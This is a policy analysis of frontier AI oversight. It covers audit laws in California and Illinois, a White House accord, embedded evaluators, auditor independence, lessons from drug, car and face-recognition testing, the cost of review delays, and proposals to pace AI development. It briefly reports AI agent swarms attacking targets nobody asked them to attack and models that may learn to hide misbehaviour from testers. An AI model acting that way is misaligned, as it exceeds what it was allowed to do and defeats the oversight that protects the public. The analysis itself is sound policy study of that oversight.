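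Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards yet and that a registry without them "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but she had a point, because a registry can show who is allowed to audit without showing who audits well. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements, MLex (2026) reports.

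### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve, for example, weapons or an AI system that escapes human control.

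The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to publish a framework explaining how it handles such risks. From 2028, the company must also hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the law's requirements, including its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

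The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published in redacted form. But the company can make the auditor read them on company premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law refers to "materials" and does not clearly let auditors run their own tests on a model. It does require companies to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model.

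Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company decides what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must explain its redactions where it can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, so they may struggle to judge whether the redactions are justified.

A bad report doesn't stop a model's release. The attorney general can sue a company that has broken its own framework or skipped the audit, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rule. The published report might hurt such a company more than the fine, unless too much of it is redacted.

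### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is one page long and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

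The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

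Press accounts of the accord mention no rules on who pays the auditor or how much it can see, and no duty to publish its report. A board committee can still be useful, because directors can overrule managers who want to ignore a bad finding. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for its measures to become law later.

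### Evaluators inside the company

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic has since chosen the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that the evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk to the staff who build it.

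This access could help with problems that a 30-day test before release can't solve, such as telling whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour. An evaluator who works there all year can see how the model behaves on real work, and might notice if managers dropped a test that gave an awkward result.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Together, they would spend about $400 million a year, 40 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The money is for building evaluation capacity generally, so not all of it will go to testing Anthropic's models.

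Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but wants the funding to come eventually from governments or a pooled fund. It is also discussing a pilot with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own resources. The evaluators can report incidents and inform the public, but there are no agreed standards yet for what they may see or disclose.

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose the terms of their access. They also want each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. The letter's first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it examines. Accenture may not meet this condition, because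 in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the legal scholar Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | White House accord | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | Normally the company, from the registry | The developer | The developer | Anthropic |
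| Who pays? | The developer may | Normally the company | The developer | No published rule | Anthropic, for now |
| What can the auditor see? | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the audit | All materials it reasonably needs, with limits on copying | No published rule | About as much as an employee |
| What becomes public? | No duty to publish findings | Details of the auditor | A summary and a redacted report | No published duty | No agreed standard yet |
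| What follows a bad report? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Possible fines, but no block on release | The board committee has the problem fixed | Anthropic decides |

### When the client pays

In all of these schemes, the company being examined can usually choose and pay its examiner. It can often limit what the examiner sees, and it can hire someone else next time. Some commenters on *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that companies could capture the auditors they hire.

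Illinois and California both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, which rules out the crudest kind of corruption. But an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a financial reason to please the developer. If it earns $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years, a harsh report in the first year puts the remaining $8 million at risk. The developer can dismiss the auditor without giving a reason, and other auditors who see this may soften their own reports.

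Evidence from another industry suggests the effect can be very large. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

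Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

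The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Honest reports mattered because Gujarat's regulator could punish plants or even close them. An honest audit of an AI developer might change much less if no authority could act on it.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. AI audits also differ from pollution audits, so the result is an imperfect guide. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but an AI evaluator has to choose the tasks and decide how hard to push the model. Those choices give the evaluator more room to please a client without lying. Large AI developers may care more about their reputations than a small dye factory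 does, which would reduce that risk.

### How a clearinghouse would work

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, to make auditors independent of the developers they audit. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditing firms, assign them to developers and collect the fees that support the system.

An auditor with $8 million of future work at stake would then have much less to fear from writing a harsh report, because its next job would come from the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could also withdraw the auditor's accreditation for careless work. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. To get the full benefit, the clearinghouse would probably also need to have a second firm repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

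The plan's biggest weakness is that the fee is voluntary. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a member could leave after a bad report. Congress could make membership compulsory, or the government could buy AI only from members. The clearinghouse would also need rules on what auditors can see, because a neutral auditor can't find much if the developer chooses which documents to share.

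A shortage of auditors could be another problem. NTIA reported in 2024 that commenters thought there were too few people able to evaluate AI systems. If only three firms could test a frontier model, random assignment would make little difference to a developer that had good relations with all three. Steady fees might draw more firms into the market, but training their staff would take time.

As a federal body, the clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. A White House that disliked an auditor's findings could press the clearinghouse to stop giving that auditor work. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes an alternative in which an independent non-profit runs a pooled fund and decides who qualifies as an assessor. That would give politicians less influence, but the fund would depend on companies continuing to contribute.

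### The case for private governance

Private testers can move faster than most governments. California has given itself until 2028 to write the rules for designating auditors, and the models those auditors will examine probably don't exist yet. A private firm can hire a virologist next month and pay her the salary she asks for, while CAISI has to fit her into a federal pay grade. Much of the expertise is already at private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

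Competition between methods is also valuable, because different methods can catch flaws that a single official test may miss. Suppose each of three auditors has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 78% (1 − 0.6³) if their methods are independent, but stays close to 40% if they all use the same method. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues that a market for AI assurance would reward rigour and better methods, and that it makes sense to build one before a crisis. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it is promoting its own model.

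Private bodies also have some protection from politicians. The White House would have a harder time controlling half a dozen firms and non-profits with their own money than it has had controlling CAISI, especially if some of them were abroad.

These advantages depend heavily on who chooses the auditor. If developers choose, auditors may compete to be quick and undemanding, much as Gujarat's did. If a clearinghouse, an insurer or a large buyer chooses, auditors have more reason to compete on finding real problems. Competition can therefore improve testing, but probably only once developers no longer choose their own auditors.

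### What private auditors lack

Private auditors usually lack the classified knowledge that some weapons-related tests require. Security clearances would help, and many defence contractors already have cleared staff. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so for the most sensitive tests, officials would regain much of the control over auditors that private governance is supposed to remove.

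Auditors also have no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or to stop its release, and an embedded evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows it. Private firms could do most of the routine checking, but a public authority would still have to deal with a developer that refused an audit or ignored its findings.

Auditors may find it difficult even to warn the authorities. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but it puts no such duty on their auditors, who may have signed confidentiality agreements. Lawmakers could easily fix this by giving auditors a right to warn the state about a serious danger despite any such agreement.

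## Does government testing slow a technology down?

Testing takes time, whether officials or private auditors do it. The administration wants to fund tests without slowing development, partly because it thinks measurement helps a technology progress while gatekeeping holds it back. Three older American programmes offer some evidence on this. The government tests face recognition software without restricting its sale. It rates cars in crash tests and sets compulsory safety standards for them. It keeps new drugs off the market until officials approve them.

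### Face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software in repeated rounds. Developers choose whether to take part, and NIST publishes the results. In one type of test, the software searches a large database for the person in a photograph. In 2010 the best software failed in about 5% of searches. The figure was 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to SEN, a security trade magazine. The 2018 round covered 127 algorithms from 39 developers, which NIST described as the bulk of the industry. By then 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013.

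The tests clearly didn't stop progress, but they probably weren't the main cause of it. NIST tested the software before both periods of improvement, yet accuracy improved by at most 30% between the first two rounds, according to Biometric Update, while errors fell by 95% between the second and third. By 2018 all the top algorithms used convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning design that suits images, and NIST itself credited them with the gains. Researchers had widely adopted these networks after one won ImageNet, an academic image-recognition contest, in 2012. So public measurement may have helped start the advance, but if so, a university benchmark probably did more than the government's tests.

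NIST's results are more likely to have helped the better software spread. A police force that ran 1,000 searches with the best software of 2014 would have missed about 40 matches, compared with 2 using the best of 2018. Patrick Grother, one of NIST's testers, concluded that users would need to update their technology. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) reports that NIST suggested organisations consider reopening their contracts to find a new supplier. Buyers would have had less reason to believe a vendor making the same claim about its own product.

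Nobody needed NIST's permission to sell face recognition software, so this case can't show what would have happened if NIST had been able to block sales. It also differs from AI evaluation because a face search has a right answer, and developers, buyers and testers all want fewer errors. When CAISI tests whether a model can break into a network, a high score is bad news for the public, and publishing a ranking could show criminals which models would help them most.

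NIST also measured how accurate the software was, not what a police force or an authoritarian government might do with it. Better accuracy made both legitimate use and abuse easier. Much of what governments want to learn about frontier models is how they could be abused. Governments also have less time to find out. NIST could wait four years between rounds, but if the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold in four years.

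### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has set minimum standards for vehicle parts since the mid-1960s, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). It also crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, but a car with a poor rating can stay on sale if it meets the standards. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the compulsory standards without needing the agency's approval before sale, though the agency can later test the vehicles and order a recall.

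Vehicle safety technologies saved an estimated 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than 330,000 of them through seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The estimate comes from Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, which used a statistical model to combine the effects of nearly all the life-saving equipment introduced since about 1960.

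The standards don't deserve credit for all of this. The count starts several years before they existed, and it measures the effect of all the equipment, including some that carmakers fitted before anyone required it. State laws on wearing seat belts also deserve some of the credit. The estimate can't isolate the effect of the star ratings either, because a company that improves its airbags may be obeying a standard, trying to earn another star, or both.

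The standards apparently cost little for what they achieved. Meeting the core standards added about $710 to the cost of a car in the 2002 model year, or roughly $544,000 for each life saved that year. US agencies usually value a saved life at several million dollars. These figures leave out any innovation that the rules discouraged, which is much harder to measure.

Ratings would probably do less for AI than for cars. Someone buying a family car wants the passengers to survive a crash, so a good rating can increase sales. A criminal choosing an AI model doesn't care about his victims and might prefer the model with the worst rating. Ratings could still help a hospital choose a reliable assistant, but they give buyers little reason to pay to protect strangers. The case for a compulsory minimum standard is therefore stronger where most of the victims are not customers.

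But a good minimum standard is harder to write for AI than for cars. Testers can repeat a crash into a wall, and a car that passes in January will crash in much the same way in June. NHTSA could also study records of real crashes to find out what was killing people. Nobody has comparable records of epidemics engineered with an AI model's help, and governments want to set a standard before one happens.

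### Drugs

Drug approval is the clearest American example of preclearance. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The act let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide.

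Approval times then fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002, or almost seven months, to the fees and targets in the 1992 law and its renewal. Most of the effect came in the first five years. The rest of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

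The old delays had harmed patients. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access to drugs gave patients the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost because of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times that figure. However, the harm estimate is based on withdrawn drugs, so it may miss harm from drugs that proved riskier than expected but stayed on sale.

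Other research is less reassuring about safety. The economist Mary Olson found that shorter reviews in the early 1990s were associated with more serious adverse reactions, but other studies found no change in the proportion of new drugs withdrawn. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported that in 1997 Congress cut the target for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the target for priority reviews at 6. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal.

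The deadline may not have caused these problems, because a drug with ambiguous trial results could both take longer to review and be riskier. But a deadline could plausibly lead tired reviewers to approve a drug they would otherwise have studied for another month. A later study found more withdrawals and more black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label. Discussing these findings, the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills suggests that reviewers may have approved drugs with unresolved safety questions because the FDA could order further studies afterwards.

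Preclearance did delay new drugs, and the delays probably caused many deaths. But much of the delay went away once the FDA had more money and a timetable, even though Congress kept the approval requirement. An AI agency with the power to block releases and about 30 staff might easily cause delays like the FDA's before 1992. If Congress wants an agency to have that power, it should pay for enough reviewers from the start.

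Deadlines need similar care. The FDA's deadlines are targets, and a drug can't go on sale just because the agency misses one. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an overloaded agency would let models through without finishing its review. Critics of the drug fees also complained that the fees made the FDA depend on the companies it regulated. A compulsory fee for AI testing would draw the same complaint, although Congress could collect the fee and set the agency's budget separately.

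A drug is a fixed molecule that the company tests in patients for a stated use, while a developer may change an AI model several times in a year and customers will find uses nobody listed. A review as long as the FDA's would make little sense at the current speed of AI development, because the length of tasks that models can complete would grow more than tenfold in 14 months. But a delayed drug can leave a patient with no treatment at all, whereas people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the previous one, which may be only a few months old.

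### What would a 30-day window cost?

The June 2026 executive order lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. We can judge how long that is for an AI company by comparing it with how long a model usually leads Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60% of that median.

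The 60% figure probably overstates the commercial damage, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the same company made both models. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 on the index against 150.0. That gap is well within the margin of error, and OpenAI lost little when its own newer model took the lead. Epoch's scores put OpenAI in the lead from 10 June 2025, with three models in a row, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. Thirty days is about 19% of those 161 days.

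The effect of a review also depends on who has to wait. If every developer has a 30-day review, each new leading model is released 30 days late, but so is the model that replaces it, so the lead lasts just as long. A company falls behind only relative to rivals that skip the review, such as foreign developers or domestic ones that decline to join a voluntary scheme.

Another way to measure the delay is by how much ability users would be missing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can handle at roughly four months, so a 30-day delay is about a quarter of the doubling time. If the newest model could handle software tasks that take a person 12 hours, users would be limited to a model that could handle tasks of about 10 hours.

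The administration fears losing its lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table shows 30 days as a share of each period.

| What the 30 days are compared with | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch's index | About 7 weeks | About 60% |
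| OpenAI's run at the top in 2025 | 161 days | 19% |
| One doubling of task length | About 4 months | 25% |
| American lead over China, according to Amodei | 6 to 12 months | 8% to 16% |

Delays to individual releases don't normally add up. A company that releases four models a year and waits 30 days for each one can train the next model while officials examine the current one. The public therefore gets every model a month late, and the delay doesn't grow to four months by the end of the year.

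The gap could grow if the wait slowed the company's research, for example if a rule stopped staff from using the new model during the review. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and staff without the newest model would still have the previous one. Even so, keeping a new model from staff for a month would probably slow progress more than delaying its sale by a month.

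### Why the real delay could be shorter or longer

Suppose a review takes R days, the company has W days of its own work to do at the same time, and a dispute over the result takes another D days. The review then delays the launch by R − W + D days, or by D days if W is larger than R.

| Case | R | W | D | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has already finished its own work | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 days |
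| Three weeks of safety work run alongside the review | 30 | 21 | 0 | 9 days |
| Five weeks of safety work run alongside it | 30 | 35 | 0 | None |
| Officials find a flaw, and fixing and retesting it takes 24 days | 30 | 21 | 24 | 33 days |
| Officials extend the review by 30 days | 60 | 21 | 0 | 39 days |

Reviews can overlap with other work. OpenAI said it had spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol before its preview, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. If government testers had worked during those weeks, much of a 30-day review might have added no delay. Because OpenAI was still changing the safeguards, the testers could have measured the model's underlying abilities early and tested the final safeguards at the end, which would still have avoided most of the delay.

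Under the executive order, the review comes before the trusted-partner stage, so it also delays the partners who are supposed to use the model for defence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. AI appears to have found many of them. If officials keep a model that can find such flaws from defenders for a month, some flaws stay open a month longer. Officials could avoid this by letting a few defenders start work during the review.

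Disputes are probably the greatest danger to a launch schedule, because they can go on indefinitely. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ended within three weeks, but they came without a timetable. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late July companies still didn't know how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model or whether the scheme was really voluntary. A short review with unclear rules could therefore disrupt a launch schedule more than a longer one with a fixed end.

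OpenAI's complaint about Sol was partly about control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". Officials could test a model for 30 days without choosing who gets it afterwards, so Altman's objection doesn't apply to every review.

Companies have also chosen delays longer than 30 days. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve Anthropic's safety and security. He called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Press reports disagree about what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. Mathur reports that Anthropic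 moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January.

If Mathur is right, the delay is a bigger sacrifice than a review before release, because it pushes back everything that comes after it. In his essay, Amodei also mentions separate pauses on releases while the company improved its safeguards. Anthropic's choice shows that a leading developer thinks it can survive a six-week delay, but a less wealthy rival may not be able to. A company can also cancel its own delay if a competitor gets too far ahead.

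### Do trusted tests speed adoption?

The Action Plan also argues the opposite, that good tests would speed up AI because distrust and unclear standards discourage organisations from using it. If so, faster sales afterwards might make up for a month spent on testing. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

NIST's face recognition results gave organisations a reason to replace old software and showed them which products were better. But we can't tell from falling error rates how many organisations switched because of the tests. Some would have heard about the new software from vendors, and others may have stayed with their existing supplier.

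Drug approval probably increases trust as well, since few doctors could check a new medicine themselves. We can't measure this by comparing approved drugs with unapproved ones, because companies can't sell the unapproved ones. The example also poses a problem for the administration, because doctors may trust the FDA partly for its power to refuse a drug. If so, a voluntary test that no model can fail would earn less trust.

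Hundreds of millions of people started using AI chatbots without waiting for a government test, so the lack of one evidently wasn't much of an obstacle for ordinary users. A trusted test result could help hospitals, banks and public agencies most, because they have to justify their purchases and may be liable for mistakes. But the test would have to cover the product they want to buy and the job they want it to do. A hospital choosing a tool to summarise patient records, for example, would learn very little from a classified test of how well the underlying model can hack.

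Tests could speed adoption only if the results were also public, and CAISI has published little about American models. The current American system therefore gives buyers few results to act on.

Tests can also slow adoption, and sometimes they should. If a published test shows that an AI assistant invents drug doses, hospitals should stop buying it. A fair measure of success would therefore be whether buyers end up with better tools, not just more of them.

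The government could find out fairly cheaply whether testing speeds or slows adoption. When federal agencies are considering an AI tool, officials could give a random half of them CAISI's results immediately and the other half six months later. They could then compare how quickly each group bought the tool, how often it chose something else, and how many of its purchases were still in use a year later. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that testing speeds adoption is too weak to offset the drawbacks of a delay.

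### Small firms

Most small AI companies don't train frontier models, so a review limited to the most capable models would rarely apply to them. Illinois's audit law exempts smaller companies outright. A rule based on a model's capabilities could cover a small company with an unusually good model. That may be right if the model is dangerous, because a stolen password or a home-made pathogen does the same damage whatever the developer's size.

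But the same review would be a heavier burden for a small company. If a review costs $500,000 in staff time and computing, that is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 2.5% for one that takes in $20 million. Delay is also more dangerous for a young company with only one product. If it has enough cash for 18 months and no other income, a 30-day wait uses up about one-eighteenth of that cash.

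Governments can reduce this burden without dropping the test. The FDA, for example, waives its application fee for a small company's first drug. An AI agency could supply the computing and run the tests itself, so the company would only have to provide the model and answer questions. It could also publish its forms and deadlines, which would be more helpful to a company with no staff in Washington.

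A review would affect many small firms mainly as customers, because they build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of them could tolerate a known delay of a few weeks. A sudden shutdown like Fable 5's is much worse, since a product that depends on the model may stop working overnight.

Voluntary public tests can help small firms as well. A little-known developer can't afford the advertising of a large one, but it can point to a good score from NIST. That may be one reason so many companies entered the face recognition tests.

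### Open-weight developers

Whether a government review applies to open-weight models depends on how officials set the threshold. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. A review that covers only the most capable models at any moment would usually exclude them. But if officials set the threshold at a fixed level of hacking ability, open models will reach it about four months after closed models do.

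A fixed threshold makes more sense if the concern is what attackers can do, but it would be much harder on open developers. A closed model that exceeds the threshold can still be sold with safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so testers have to assume that attackers will get its full ability. If release depended on preventing misuse, an open developer might be able to pass only by making the model less capable, so the rule would come close to banning the open release of models above the threshold.

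The federal framework reportedly avoids this by leaving out open models, which gives their developers a modest advantage. If closed models were released 30 days later and open models were not delayed, the average gap between them would shrink from about four months to three.

Covering open models would remove that advantage but be unfair in another way, because an American review would bind American developers but not the Chinese companies that make many of the best open models. A compromise would be to test open models above the threshold but leave the release decision to the developer. Defenders would get at least some warning, and the review would delay an American developer's release by no more than its own length.

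## What is the case for slowing development instead?

Some researchers, company leaders and members of Congress want to slow AI development on purpose, because they think models are improving faster than anyone can learn to test or control them. A review before release also delays a launch, but only as a side effect.

### Why better tests might not be enough

One reason to slow development is that tests take a long time to build. CAISI and Scale AI needed 20 months to produce their first benchmark. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in that time. If it doubled every eight months instead, it would grow less than sixfold, and the finished test would be much better matched to the models it had to measure.

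More funding would speed up evaluation somewhat, because testers could hire more staff, build several tests at once and start earlier. But it wouldn't shorten some tests, such as a laboratory trial in which novices need eight weeks to finish their tasks.

Testers can also miss a danger that hasn't occurred to them. In the summer of 2026, developers were measuring how well their models could hack when they found out by accident that some would attack real organisations outside the test. More money would pay for a wider range of tests and make such surprises less likely, but nobody can list every danger to test for.

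Some dangers also arise before any release test. A model can do damage while its developer is still training it or trying it out. Staff may also use it to help build its successor, which may then help to build the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and whether to curb it is the biggest question in the debate over pacing, according to the introduction to Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. A bigger testing budget would not help much unless testers also had access to models during training and internal use.

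The last part of the argument is that companies in a race can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race, and rank the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell lists company A's ranking first, then company B's.

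| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get their second-worst outcome, although both would prefer to slow down together.

Some company leaders describe their preferences differently. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about other countries in February. If they mean it, they rank slowing down together above racing ahead alone, and the 3s and 4s in the table change places. Each company would then slow down if it were sure the other would too, so reliable information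 about rivals might be enough. With the original rankings, the companies would also need penalties.

Funding more tests of dangerous abilities doesn't change these incentives. But Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, so "can't slow down alone" is too strong. A company with a lead can withstand a short delay, but probably not a year-long one.

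### Three ways to slow down

People who want to slow AI development disagree about how much of it to stop and for how long. Some want a permanent ban. Others want a pause that lasts for a set time or until a condition is met. Others want a managed pace, in which companies keep building better models but have to wait at certain points for safety work to catch up.

The best-known early proposal came in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to pause development for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but the companies carried on. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a conditional ban on superintelligence and had over 50,000 signatures by the time AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

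### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

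The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to back an international project to build the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reproduces the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks so many senior people were willing to sign because the request was modest. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

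The signatories were still a small minority of the staff at their companies. A count that thezvi quotes found 546 names from Anthropic (9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Most employees may never have considered signing, so the figures don't show that the rest disagreed, but the letter can't be said to represent the view of the industry's workforce.

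Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was far too mild. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately.

### Amodei's essays

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers)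 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast is a personal judgement, and Amodei gives no calculation for it. His broader point is more persuasive. The harm from an uncontrolled agent depends on both its behaviour and its abilities, so if abilities improve quickly and behaviour doesn't, the kind of incident that is harmless one year could be serious the next.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In hindsight, he also rejected the 2023 pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that today's models are a "gold mine" for that research, so an extra year or two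 would now be worth having.

In November, Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The last principle would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

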